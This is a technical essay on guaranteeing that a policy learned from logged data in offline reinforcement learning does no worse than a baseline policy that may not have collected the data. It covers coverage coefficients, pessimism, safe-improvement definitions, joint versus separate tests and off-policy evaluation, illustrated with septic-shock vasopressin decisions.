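# Improving on a baseline policy that did not collect the data in offline reinforcement learning

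## Offline learning, the three policies involved, and data coverage

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. An algorithm searches for a policy (a rule that maps each situation to an action) that will collect as much reward as possible over time. Most methods learn by trial and error, usually in a simulator. Offline reinforcement learning instead uses a fixed log of past decisions and their consequences, without further trials. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, name clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education as natural uses, because the environment then includes patients, users or students, who are hard to simulate accurately. These settings usually have a policy in place already, and its replacement should do no worse. How well a log can show that it will do no worse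 depends a good deal on which policy made the recorded decisions.

For example, patients in septic shock receive norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, and doctors must decide whether and when to add a second drug, vasopressin. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, trained a policy for this decision on the records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. Every hour, the policy recommends either starting vasopressin or waiting. They then applied it to the records of 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals. Clinicians there had started vasopressin in 31% of patients, at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.37 µg/kg/min. The learned policy would have started it in 87%, at a median dose of 0.20. Nobody treated patients under the learned policy, so every estimate of its benefit comes from records of clinicians' decisions.

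The team also tested a few simple fixed rules, such as starting vasopressin once norepinephrine exceeds 0.7. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, objected that these rules are not clinically relevant and suggested a threshold of 0.25 as a fairer comparison. A hospital might already follow the 0.25 rule and want to train a replacement on the California records.

The problem involves three policies. The behaviour policy, μ, is the one that chose the actions in the log, in this case the California clinicians' treatment decisions. The baseline policy, π_ref, which many papers call the "reference policy", is the one the hospital requires the new policy to at least match, in this case its own 0.25 protocol. The learned policy, π̂, is whatever the algorithm outputs. Treating μ as one policy is somewhat idealised, since many doctors with different habits wrote the log. *Is Pessimism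 Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) does not need this assumption. Its analysis allows the logged actions to be chosen in any way, as long as the rewards and next states follow the true environment.

The behaviour policy μ and the baseline π_ref are the same when the log records the normal running of the system to be replaced. For example, π_ref = μ when a hospital asks whether the learned policy beats its own clinicians' past practice. They also coincide by default when nobody supplies a baseline. In that case, *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues, 2023) fits a copy of μ to the log and uses it as the baseline. The two policies differ when the protocol has changed since the log was written, or when the log comes from another institution or task. Bhardwaj and colleagues think this happens "quite often". Their example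 is robotic manipulation, where the log commonly shows activities other than the target task, so outperforming the behaviour policy would mean nothing. A guarantee for any baseline in the policy class is stronger than one that holds only for π_ref = μ.

### The decision process and its notation

The standard model is a Markov decision process, which has states s, actions a, probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for the next state, a reward R(s, a), a distribution of starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each step the policy π draws an action with probability π(a | s), the process returns the reward, and the state changes. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Most guarantees in this literature assume this property, but it may not hold in practice. The septic-shock model describes a patient's current condition by 14 hourly measurements,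 and Murray and colleagues warn that such a state leaves out trends and earlier treatment, so patients who need different care can have the same state.

The return of a policy is its expected discounted sum of rewards:

J(π) = E_π[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ]

The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. Kalimouttou and colleagues used γ = 0.99 with hourly steps, so a reward five days later counts about 30% as much as an immediate one (0.99^120 ≈ 0.30). At γ = 0.90, which they tried as a check, it would count for almost nothing. The value function V^π(s) is the same discounted sum of rewards for a process that starts in state s. The action-value function Q^π(s, a) is that sum when the first action is a and π chooses all later ones.

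Occupancy is how often, with discounting, a policy visits each state-action pair:

d^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr_π(s_t = s, a_t = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the occupancies add up to one, so the return J(π) is the average reward under d^π divided by 1 − γ. Estimating J(π) from a log therefore requires records of the state-action pairs that π would visit, and the number of other records matters little.

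### Coverage

Coverage is how well the logged pairs include those that a given policy would visit. The usual measure is the concentrability coefficient:

C(π) = max over (s, a) of d^π(s, a) / d^μ(s, a)

Zero divided by zero counts as zero, and any other number divided by zero counts as infinity. The coefficient is 1 for the behaviour policy and at least 1 for any other policy, because both occupancies sum to 1.

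Suppose clinicians must decide once per case whether to start vasopressin or wait, and in a log of 1,000 cases they waited 900 times and started it 100 times. A policy that always waits has C = 1/0.9, or about 1.1. One that picks either action with equal probability has C = 0.5/0.1 = 5, and one that always starts the drug has C = 10. Statistical error in these problems grows roughly as √(C/N) for a log of N records. For the always-start policy, this is √(10/1000) = 1/√100, so the error depends only on the 100 cases in which clinicians started the drug. If they had never started it, C would be infinite for every policy that starts it with any probability above zero.

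With more than one step, the policy must also reach the states in the log. A patient who gets vasopressin early may pass through conditions that no late-treated patient ever shows, so a log can contain both actions in abundance and still cover an early-start protocol badly. In another respect, having states helps. Jiang and Xie describe a process with one state and two actions, logged by coin toss. Importance sampling, which reweights whole trajectories by the ratio of action probabilities, needs weights as large as 2^H to evaluate a policy that always picks the same action for H steps. At 20 steps that is over a million. The concentrability coefficient of the same policy is 2, because every trajectory keeps passing through the same state. (The septic-shock team evaluated its policy with a weighted form of importance sampling, over stays of up to 120 hourly steps, which is a reason to read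 the estimated gain with some caution.)

The learner cannot improve coverage. As Steier (2025) explains in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, coverage is inherited from the behaviour policy, and nobody can compute the optimal policy's coverage coefficient exactly because that policy is unknown. A baseline's coefficient is only slightly easier to compute. The hospital knows its protocol exactly, but d^π_ref also depends on how patients respond to it, and the log may not contain those responses.

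The maximum ratio is also a coarse measure of coverage, and recent work uses finer ones. Jiang and Xie show that when the value of a state-action pair is a weighted sum of a few features, the log need only cover the directions in feature space that the policy uses. This condition can be met even when C(π) is infinite. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) weakens the coverage requirement further by averaging over a Bayesian posterior on models instead of taking the worst model. These refinements use assumed structure to make up for missing records, so they are only as reliable as those assumptions.

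Theorems differ in which policies they require the data to cover. All-policy coverage bounds C(π) for every policy in the class, a strong requirement that sometimes no log of reasonable size can meet. Jiang and Xie note that if every sequence of H choices leads to a different state, the largest coefficient is at least the number of sequences, whatever the log contains. With two choices at each of ten steps, that is at least 1,024. Single-policy coverage bounds C(π) only for the policy that the learned policy is compared with. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes the field's move from all-policy to single-policy coverage. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) reports that algorithms without built-in protection against overestimation typically need all-policy coverage.

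### Overestimation of rarely logged actions

Suppose an algorithm estimates the reward of each action from the log and picks the action with the highest estimate. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can fail even when the log consists almost entirely of the best action. One action always gives a reward of 1/2, and each of the others gives 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. The others appear in the log perhaps once each. Any that gave 1 on its single trial has an estimated reward of 1, so the algorithm picks it over the best action. With ten of these other actions, each tried once, the chance that at least one has an estimate of 1 is 1 − 0.75^10, or about 94%. The paper proves that for any log size from 500 up, and any amount below 0.3 on a reward scale of 0 to 1, there is a problem in which the best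 action has more than 90% of the logging probability and this method still earns less than the best action by that amount on average.

Errors in the estimated values of actions missing from the log are a bigger problem in sequential settings. Many algorithms fit Q(s, a) to the observed reward plus γ times the highest estimated Q in the next state. If an action never appears in the log in that next state, its estimate is an extrapolation and can be too high or too low. Taking the maximum favours estimates that are too high, and the same update then spreads the error to earlier states. An online learner would try the overrated action, get the poor reward and correct its estimate, but an offline learner can't collect that data.

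An inequality in Jiang and Xie shows where the loss comes from. Let f be an estimate of the optimal Q-function, π_f the policy that picks the action with the highest f, π* the optimal policy, and Tf the reward plus the discounted best f of the next state, averaged over next states. Then

J(π*) − J(π_f) ≤ (1/(1 − γ)) · ( E[Tf − f] under d^π* + E[f − Tf] under d^π_f )

The average under d^π* is large when f is too low along the path of the best policy, and the average under d^π_f is large when f is too high along the path of the policy the algorithm chose. Controlling the second average requires data that cover π_f. Since π_f isn't known before training, the safe assumption is that the data must cover every policy the algorithm might choose. Jin and colleagues similarly split the error in two. They call the error along the optimal path intrinsic uncertainty and prove that no algorithm can eliminate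 it. They call the error along the chosen path spurious correlation, which can be removed.

### Pessimism

The remedy is to judge each action by a lower bound on its value. For the one-step case, Rashidinejad and colleagues subtract from the average reward of action a a penalty that shrinks with its number of records N(a):

b(a) = √( log(2|A|/δ) / (2N(a)) )

where |A| is the number of actions and δ the probability with which the bounds may fail. With two actions and δ = 5%, an action logged once has a penalty of about 1.48 and an action logged 900 times one of about 0.05. The lucky action with its single perfect reward now scores −0.48, the reliable one scores 0.45, and the algorithm picks the reliable one.

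The proof that this works is short. Write r(a) for the true reward, L(a) for the lower bound and â for the chosen action. Then, for any action a,

r(â) ≥ L(â) ≥ L(a) ≥ r(a) − 2b(a)

The first step holds because L is a lower bound, the second because â has the highest L, and the third because the estimate errs by at most b(a). The bound on the loss depends only on how well the log covers the comparison action a, which need not be optimal. In the log with 900 waits and 100 starts, the chosen action falls at most 0.10 short of always waiting and at most 0.30 short of always starting. If the log has no records of the comparison action, the loss could be as large as the whole reward range, so the bound guarantees nothing.

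For sequential problems Jiang and Xie give the corresponding theorem. Under conditions on the class F of candidate value functions, a pessimistic algorithm with n logged transitions satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to a constant factor,

J(π_cp) − J(π̂) ≤ (V_max/(1 − γ)) · √( C(π_cp) · log(|F||Π|/δ) / n )

for a comparator π_cp in the policy class Π, where V_max is the largest possible return. The version without pessimism is nearly the same formula with the largest C(π) over all of Π in place of C(π_cp). Four times the coefficient takes four times the data for the same bound.

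An algorithm can improve on the behaviour policy even when the data do not cover the optimal policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that no algorithm can guarantee an improvement when the optimal policy's coefficient is infinite, but this is too strong. If the two-action example included a third treatment that was the best but that no clinician ever used, the optimal policy would have an infinite coefficient. The 1,000 records would still be enough to tell whether starting or waiting is better, provided their effects differ enough, and always choosing the better of the two would beat the clinicians' mixture of them.

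One general way to be pessimistic is to keep every model of the environment that fits the log, a set called the version space, and choose the policy with the highest worst-case return across those models. This is absolute pessimism, whereas relative pessimism takes the worst case of the difference from a baseline. Practical systems often use a simpler method and penalise the learned policy for departing from the logged actions. Jiang and Xie consider the usual logarithmic penalty weak, since small departures at each step can compound into a very different trajectory. The penalty also pulls the learned policy towards μ, regardless of where π_ref is.

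Absolute pessimism can fall short of a good baseline for a related reason. Suppose the log contains only waiting, with an average reward of 0.4, and the baseline is the hospital's protocol, which is always to start. Starting has a true reward of 0.7, but the log has no record of it. A model in which starting gives a reward of 0 fits the log perfectly, so the worst case for starting is 0 and the algorithm selects waiting. The learned policy then equals the behaviour policy but falls 0.3 below the baseline.

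## What a guarantee of improvement over a baseline promises

In the example above, the learned policy fell 0.3 below the hospital's protocol. A safe policy improvement guarantee limits such losses. It has the form

Pr( J(π̂) ≥ J(π_ref) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

where the slack ζ is the loss that the user will tolerate and δ is the probability that the loss may exceed it. If the protocol earns 0.7 and the hospital sets ζ = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the new policy must have at least a 95% chance of earning 0.65 or more. Not every paper uses the letters this way. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, write ζ for a guaranteed gain.

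"Safe" has a narrow meaning here. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) note that the new policy may be slightly worse than the baseline because of the slack, and that the guarantee doesn't limit how often the policy reaches dangerous states. They add a separate restriction on actions to limit how often this happens. Because J is an average, a policy can also meet the guarantee and still treat some patients worse than the protocol did.

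### What the slack and the failure probability cost

The probability is usually taken over logs. If the same environment produced many logs, the method would fail on at most a share δ of them. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) instead keeps the log fixed and takes the probability over environments, weighted by how plausible each one is given the log and a prior. The difference matters when the log covers the baseline poorly. If an action never appears in the log, the prior for that action usually stays unchanged, so the Bayesian guarantee then depends on whether the prior was reasonable.

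A small δ is much cheaper than a small ζ. Laroche and colleagues give a number of records that is enough for the simplest method, which fits a model to the log and picks the best policy in that model. The method meets the guarantee if every state-action pair has at least

N = ( 8 V_max² / (ζ² (1 − γ)²) ) · log( 2 |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ )

records, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and V_max bounds the size of the return. Take a grid of 25 states with four actions, γ = 0.95 and V_max = 1. For ζ = 0.1 and δ = 5%, the formula asks for about 8.2 million records of every pair. Lowering δ to 0.5% adds only 9% to that, but halving ζ multiplies it by four. The formula is a sufficient condition and probably a very loose one. Still, it shows why practical methods such as SPIBB, which copies the baseline wherever records are scarce, do not wait for the whole table to fill up.

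The probability δ also has to account for the search that produced π̂. Suppose an analyst tests 20 candidate policies, none better than the baseline, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) handles this by splitting the log, choosing k candidates on one part and testing each on the other with a failure probability of δ/k. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) argues that splitting wastes data when effects are small compared with the noise. It uses the whole log for both steps and limits how much any single record can influence the choice of candidates, a technique from differential privacy.

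### Weak, strong and robust improvement

The formula for the guarantee contains π_ref but not μ, so it leaves open who collected the data. Xie, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2022), in *ARMOR*, an early version of the 2023 paper by Bhardwaj and colleagues, supply the missing distinction. They say that an algorithm has a policy improvement guarantee if

J(π_ref) − J(π̂) ≤ o(N)/N

where N is the number of records and o(N) stands for any quantity that grows more slowly than N. Any shortfall must therefore vanish as the log grows. The guarantee is weak if it requires π_ref = μ. It is strong if the user may choose any π_ref in the policy class Π, whatever policy collected the data. Xie and colleagues remark that what the literature calls safe policy improvement is usually the weak kind.

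A weak or strong guarantee is also robust if it holds for a range of hyperparameters that the user knows before training. Hyperparameters are settings such as the weight of a penalty or the size of the version space. Offline, the user cannot try several values and run the resulting policies to see which works best, as they could online. A theorem that guarantees improvement for some unknown setting is therefore of little practical use.

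Robust weak guarantees are fairly easy to obtain. An algorithm with a large enough penalty for departing from the logged actions imitates μ, so the user knows in advance that large penalties are safe if the baseline is μ. With another baseline, a large penalty can do harm, as it would for the hospital whose log contains only waiting. Xie and colleagues' method, ARMOR, has a robust strong guarantee. Its hyperparameter sets the size of the version space, and every value large enough to keep the true environment in that space is safe for any baseline in Π.

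### Returning the baseline

Returning the baseline itself trivially satisfies any of these guarantees, even the strong and robust version, because J(π̂) = J(π_ref) and the guarantee holds with ζ = 0 and δ = 0. A hospital, for example, could keep its present protocol. The algorithm doesn't have to use the logged data, so coverage is irrelevant, and there are no hyperparameters to set. It only needs a baseline that it can run. Bhardwaj and colleagues also assume this, since their method can query π_ref for its action in any state.

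A strong guarantee by itself is therefore weak evidence that a method is useful. Xie and colleagues call an improvement nontrivial if the worst-case gain over the version space is above zero. They also prove a second theorem about ARMOR that bounds how far the learned policy can fall short of any comparison policy the log covers. This bound loosens as C(π_ref) grows, or more exactly, as a version of that coefficient adapted to the model class grows. If the log contains no information about the baseline, the guarantee of no harm still holds, but the second bound may be too loose to guarantee that the method learns anything from the data.

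Experiments that count only failures can also hide the trivial solution, because a method that always returns the baseline never fails. Sawarni and colleagues therefore report how often each method returns a policy worse than the baseline and how often it returns a better one. Their algorithm finds a set of nearly optimal policies and learns to abstain for people on whom those policies disagree. It gives these people the baseline treatment, then tests the combined policy. In more than 2,000 simulated runs with δ = 0.05, the algorithm returned a worse policy at most 5% of the time. With 1,000 records or more, it also improved on the baseline more often than the alternatives. With 500 or fewer, it did worse than a simpler method that picks the policy with the highest estimated value and applies the same test.

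### Separate and joint tests

How often a method has to fall back on the baseline depends on how it compares the two policies. Write J_M(π) for the return of π in model M, and let M range over the version space. The separate test asks whether the new policy's worst case is at least as good as the baseline's best case:

min_M J_M(π̂) ≥ max_M J_M(π_ref)

The joint test asks whether the new policy does at least as well in every single model:

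J_M(π̂) ≥ J_M(π_ref) for every M

If the version space contains the true environment with probability 1 − δ, a policy that passes either test satisfies the guarantee with ζ = 0. Subtracting ζ from the right-hand side allows some slack. A policy that passes the separate test always passes the joint one, but the reverse does not hold, because the separate test can evaluate the new policy in one model and the baseline in another, even though both would run in the same environment.

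Suppose a task has two steps and no discounting. The log covers the first step well, so we know it pays 0.2 under the baseline and 0.5 under the new policy. Both policies then enter the same second step and take the same action. That action never appears in the log, so its reward is an unknown amount u between 0 and 1. In a hospital, the second step might be a follow-up drug that both protocols prescribe but no clinician in the log used.

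| | Baseline | New policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return when the unknown reward is u | 0.2 + u | 0.5 + u | 0.3 |
| Worst case, u = 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Best case, u = 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

The new policy is better by 0.3 in every model, so it passes the joint test. It fails the separate test, which compares its worst case, 0.5, with the baseline's best case, 1.2. To pass, it would need a reward of 1.2 in the first step, which is impossible if the reward per step is at most 1. More records of the first step would not change the result. Even the baseline fails the separate test against itself, because its worst case, 0.2, is below its best case, 1.2. Petrik and colleagues point out that this can happen whenever the model is uncertain enough.

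The joint test helps only with uncertainty that the two policies share. Suppose the new policy instead takes a different unlogged action in the second step, with its own unknown reward v between 0 and 1. The difference is then 0.3 + v − u, which can be as low as −0.7, so both tests reject the new policy. If the new policy takes the different action only with probability p and otherwise copies the baseline, the worst difference is 0.3 − p, so it passes the joint test as long as p is at most 0.3. With good evidence about the first step, the new policy can therefore take a limited risk in the second and still pass.

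Petrik and colleagues give a similar example with larger numbers. The optimal policy returns 11 or −9, depending on an uncertain transition, and the baseline returns 10 or −10. The optimal policy is better by 1 either way, but the separate test rejects it because its worst return, −9, is below the baseline's best, 10. They show that the resulting loss can be arbitrarily large. A method that returns the baseline whenever the separate test rejects a policy can therefore return the baseline on most problems. Laroche and colleagues tested such a method and report that its safety test always failed.

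When the baseline is the behaviour policy, a longer log narrows the range of returns that the baseline might have. If that range shrank to a single number, the two tests would be identical, because the baseline's best case would be its actual return. Petrik and colleagues similarly prove that if the model has no error on the baseline's own transitions, the policy with the best worst-case gain over the baseline also has the best worst-case return. But if the baseline takes actions that the log lacks, its range stays wide however long the log is. The joint test is useful in that case, although finding the policy with the largest joint gain is computationally hard in general.

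Statistical tests can also be built on the difference between the two policies' values. Cho and colleagues and Sawarni and colleagues both place a lower confidence bound on this difference, instead of a lower bound on one value and an upper bound on the other. They estimate the difference record by record. If both policies would choose the same action for a person, and the comparison allows no slack, that person's record contributes zero and adds no noise to the estimate.

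### Whether the baseline must have collected the data

The definition in Petrik and colleagues' paper needs only a baseline and a set of possible models, so any policy can have collected the data. In one of their experiments, a policy that acted at random collected the data, and the baseline was a different policy. Later work mostly uses the same policy as both the baseline and the data collector. Laroche and colleagues define safe policy improvement relative to the baseline that collected the data. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) write in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* that the behavioural policy is "also called baseline in this setting".

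Recent papers on sequential problems generally keep this convention. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, use the guarantee with ζ and δ given above and state that the data come from running the policy they want to improve. Galesloot and colleagues say in their introduction that the baseline collected the data, although they write the same formula for "a given baseline policy", which sounds more general. They also suggest estimating the baseline from the log when it is unknown, which would make no sense if that policy had produced none of the data. The same convention appears in work on language models. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) concerns systems that generate N answers and keep the highest-scoring one. Its "no-harm guarantee" is relative to the behaviour policy, and its rule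 falls back to a single answer unless a lower confidence bound on the gain is positive.

Wang (2026), in *The Certification Exponent*, asks how many logged episodes are needed to certify that a new policy beats the behaviour policy that produced them. A certification rule must approve the new policy with probability at most δ in every environment where it is no better than the behaviour policy. If the new policy uses actions that the log lacks, it can be certified only if it would still beat the behaviour policy when those actions earn the lowest possible reward. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the behaviour policy averages 0.5, and the new policy averages 0.6 in cases where it uses logged actions. If it uses an unlogged action in 10% of cases, its worst value is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and enough data can certify it. At 30% the worst value is 0.42, and no amount of data can certify it, even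 if it is better. Uncertainty about the shared second step cancelled in the earlier example, but uncertainty about unlogged actions cannot cancel here because the behaviour policy never takes them.

Cho and colleagues compare with a "status-quo policy" and state explicitly that it need not have collected the data. Their setting is commercial experiments, such as deciding which users should receive text messages, and the user can protect several outcomes at once. The allowed fall in each outcome is a proportion of the baseline's value, so a company could accept a fall of at most 2% in one outcome and none in another. Sawarni and colleagues also allow any baseline treatment rule.

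Both papers gain this freedom by assuming that every action in the log had at least some fixed probability c of being chosen for every kind of person. In a one-step problem, this means that C(π) is at most 1/c for every policy, so with c = 0.05 no policy has a coefficient above 20. The assumption is therefore a form of all-policy coverage, and it excludes the case where the baseline takes an action that never appears in the log. A company that randomises its own experiments can ensure that the assumption holds. It helps much less in sequential problems, where the same minimum probability at each of H steps still allows coefficients of up to (1/c)^H.

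## What logged data reveal about the behaviour policy and about another baseline

To guarantee that a new policy does no worse than a baseline, an analyst needs evidence about the returns of both. If the baseline is the behaviour policy, its return is easy to estimate because it generated every logged trajectory. For any other baseline, the analyst has to infer the return from decisions that a different policy made. This is the main statistical reason why most guarantees assume π_ref = μ.

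### Averaging the log

Suppose a log holds 1,000 one-step decisions with rewards between 0 and 1. The behaviour policy takes action a 90% of the time and action b 10% of the time. Its return is its expected reward, and the natural estimate is the average of the logged rewards. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded quantities can stray from its expected value, gives a 95% margin of error of

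√( ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 1000) ) ≈ 0.043

If the logged rewards average 0.5, J(μ) therefore lies between about 0.46 and 0.54.

The calculation assumes only that the decisions are independent and that the environment stays the same. It doesn't use the 90% and 10% figures, so the analyst doesn't need to know μ. It also doesn't require a model or the Markov property. With 1,000 trajectories, the margin is the same whether each has ten steps or a hundred, as long as the total return is scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

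Unrecorded reasons for decisions don't bias an estimate of the behaviour policy's value either. Suppose clinicians tend to give a drug to patients who look ill in ways that the record omits. The average outcome of these clinicians' patients is still a correct estimate of what the clinicians achieve. But an estimate for a different policy would count those patients' poor outcomes as effects of the drug.

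Another baseline might reverse the behaviour policy's proportions, choosing a 10% of the time and b 90%. Its return would depend mostly on b, but only about 100 of the 1,000 records show b. An analyst can estimate the return by reweighting the records or fitting a model to them, or can accept an interval that contains it.

### Importance weighting

Importance sampling multiplies each logged reward by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the logged action:

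Ĵ(π_ref) = (1/N) Σ_i w_i r_i, where w_i = π_ref(a_i) / μ(a_i)

Each record of b gets a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9 and each record of a gets 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.11. The estimate is right on average, but it relies heavily on a few records. The usual measure of this reliance is the effective sample size, N divided by the average squared weight. Here the average squared weight is 0.9 × 0.11² + 0.1 × 9² ≈ 8.11, so the 1,000 records are about as informative as 123 direct observations of the baseline, and the margin of error grows from 0.043 to roughly 0.12.

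The weights multiply across steps. After ten such steps, the average squared weight is 8.11^10, or about 1.2 billion, so 1,000 trajectories have an effective sample size of less than a millionth of one observation. A typical logged trajectory has one b and nine a's, and a weight of about 1 in 43 million. A typical baseline trajectory has nine b's and one a, which the behaviour policy produces about nine times in a billion. The estimate is still right on average, but only because very rare logs contain such a trajectory with an enormous weight, and almost every real log gives an estimate close to zero.

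Cao and colleagues call this exponential growth of the variance the "curse of horizon" and consider the method impractical for long sequences. Several variants are meant to reduce the variance. Self-normalised importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights, which keeps the estimate within the range of the rewards but introduces some bias. Per-decision importance sampling weights each reward only by the ratios up to that step, and stationary importance sampling uses ratios of occupancies instead of products. In *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) proved that neither of the last two is guaranteed to have lower variance than the plain method. They also gave conditions under which the variance of these two grows only polynomially with the horizon, while that of the plain method grows exponentially.

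Unlike the plain average, all of these methods require that the recorded state include whatever influenced both the decision and the outcome, and that the behaviour policy sometimes take each action the baseline takes. The plain and per-decision versions also need μ's action probabilities, or good estimates of them.

### Fitting a model

The second approach estimates rewards and transitions from the log and computes the baseline's return in the fitted model. In the one-step example, it averages the rewards of a and b separately, then weights each average by the baseline's probability of choosing that action. This gains little, because the average for b still comes from about 100 records.

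The gain comes with longer sequences. Suppose the ten steps all take place in the same state. The 1,000 trajectories then contain 10,000 decisions, about 1,000 of them b, and the analyst can pool them. Pooling estimates the average reward of b to within about 0.043, and the baseline's average reward per step to within about 0.04, from the same log that was useless for importance sampling. This assumes that b has the same average reward at every step, whatever came before. If b were a drug whose effect depends on earlier treatment, the pooled estimate would be precise but wrong.

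*Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a confidence interval. If the policy under evaluation collected the data, the method averages the returns. Otherwise it evaluates the policy in the fitted model. It then simulates many new logs from that model using the behaviour policy, repeats the estimate on each and uses the spread of the errors to gauge the real error. The spread reflects noise but not the error caused by actions missing from the log. If μ never takes b, no simulated log contains b either, and the model's value for b stays at the analyst's default, so the interval can be narrow and still miss the true value.

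When there are too many states to tabulate, the analyst has to assume something about the form of the value function. In *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026) assume only that the policy's Q-function is a weighted sum of known features. They prove an error bound for a standard least-squares method, which holds when the number of logged transitions, n, is large enough. The bound grows with √(C/n), like the earlier bound for pessimistic learning, where C measures how poorly the data cover the features that matter for this policy. It doesn't apply if no weighted sum of the features equals the true Q-function.

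Doubly robust estimators combine the two approaches. They start from the model's prediction and correct it with the model's weighted errors on the log. If the weights use the correct probabilities, the estimate is right on average even if the model is wrong. Ouyang, Gong and Bondell (2026), in *Bayesian Inference of Contextual Bandit Policies via Empirical Likelihood*, point out that a doubly robust estimate with a wrong model can have a larger error than importance sampling alone.

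### Bounds for actions that never appear

Suppose now that the behaviour policy always takes a, so b never appears. The baseline's return is 0.1 r(a) + 0.9 r(b). The log gives r(a), say 0.5, but we know only that r(b) lies between 0 and 1. The return is therefore between 0.05 and 0.95, an interval 0.9 wide. Importance sampling would return 0.05, the bottom of the interval, because it adds up only the logged part. A fitted model would return a number in the interval that depends on the reward it assigns to b by default.

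Khan, Saveski and Ugander (*Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, 2023) treat this as a problem of identification, because several environments with different returns would produce the same data. They split a policy's value into a part from cases where the log contains the action and a part from all other cases. They estimate the first part by importance sampling and bound the second. If the only assumption is that rewards lie in a known range, this gives the interval above, which economists call Manski bounds.

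A smoothness assumption can narrow the interval. Suppose clinicians gave b only to patients with a severity score of 5 or less, and that b earned 0.6 at a score of 5. If the expected reward changes by at most 0.05 per point, then at a score of 7 it lies between 0.5 and 0.7. The 0.05 limit can't be checked against the log at severities where nobody received b. Khan and colleagues suggest trying several limits to see how strong an assumption the conclusion needs. If no patient received b, smoothness across patients can't narrow the interval, which stays 0.9 wide.

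*Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) applies the same split to differences between treatments. It combines an estimate for the people whose treatment varies in the data with a worst-case bound for everyone else. Suppose outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and the average effect in the first group is 0.2. If the second group makes up 5% of the population, the overall effect is 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19, plus or minus 0.05, so the treatment helps on average. If the second group makes up 20%, the overall effect is between −0.04 and 0.36, so the treatment could help or harm on average.

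Another response is to estimate a different quantity that the data support better. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) lists several ways to do this, such as leaving out people whom the data cover poorly or replacing a poorly supported decision with a similar, better-supported one. *DOLCE* (2025) notes that evaluating a changed intervention is not the same as evaluating the original policy. This is a serious drawback when the original policy is a baseline. If a hospital modifies its protocol until the log covers it, the hospital learns the return of the modified protocol, but a new policy still has to beat the protocol the hospital actually uses.

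### High-confidence policy improvement

Uncertainty about the baseline is easy to overlook when a method compares the new policy with a fixed number. The best-known such method is the algorithm in Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh's *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015). It builds on their *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), which computes a lower confidence bound on one policy's return from other policies' trajectories.

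The user chooses a minimum return ρ₋ and a failure probability δ. The algorithm searches one fifth of the trajectories for a promising candidate, then applies importance sampling to the other four fifths to compute a lower bound on the candidate's return. If the bound reaches ρ₋, the algorithm outputs the candidate. Otherwise, it reports that it found no solution. As in Sawarni and colleagues' method, splitting the data makes it less likely that a candidate passes only because it happened to do well on the trajectories used to select it.

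Thomas and colleagues compared three ways to compute the bound. The first uses a concentration inequality, related to Hoeffding's, and caps very large weighted returns. Because the returns are scaled to be non-negative, the cap can only lower their average, so the lower bound stays valid. The other two, a t-test and a bootstrap, give tighter bounds but rely on approximations. On Mountain Car, a standard simulated driving task, the concentration inequality produced improvements with 900 trajectories, and the bootstrap sometimes did so with as few as 50. The test was allowed to pass worse policies in 5% of cases, but it did so in fewer than 0.6% on Mountain Car and never on the other two tasks.

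The algorithm can also run repeatedly, with each accepted policy collecting new data. The original paper put the chance of at least one bad policy in k rounds at no more than 2δ. Thomas (2017) corrected this limit to kδ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. For ten rounds at δ = 5%, the limit is 50% instead of 10%.

The baseline enters this method only through ρ₋. In the experiments, ρ₋ was an estimate of the initial policy's return. That policy also collected the first trajectories, so averaging their returns is enough to estimate it. Laroche and colleagues say that methods of this type assume the baseline's performance is known. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) similarly replaces the current driving policy once the lower bound on the candidate's return exceeds the current policy's estimated return.

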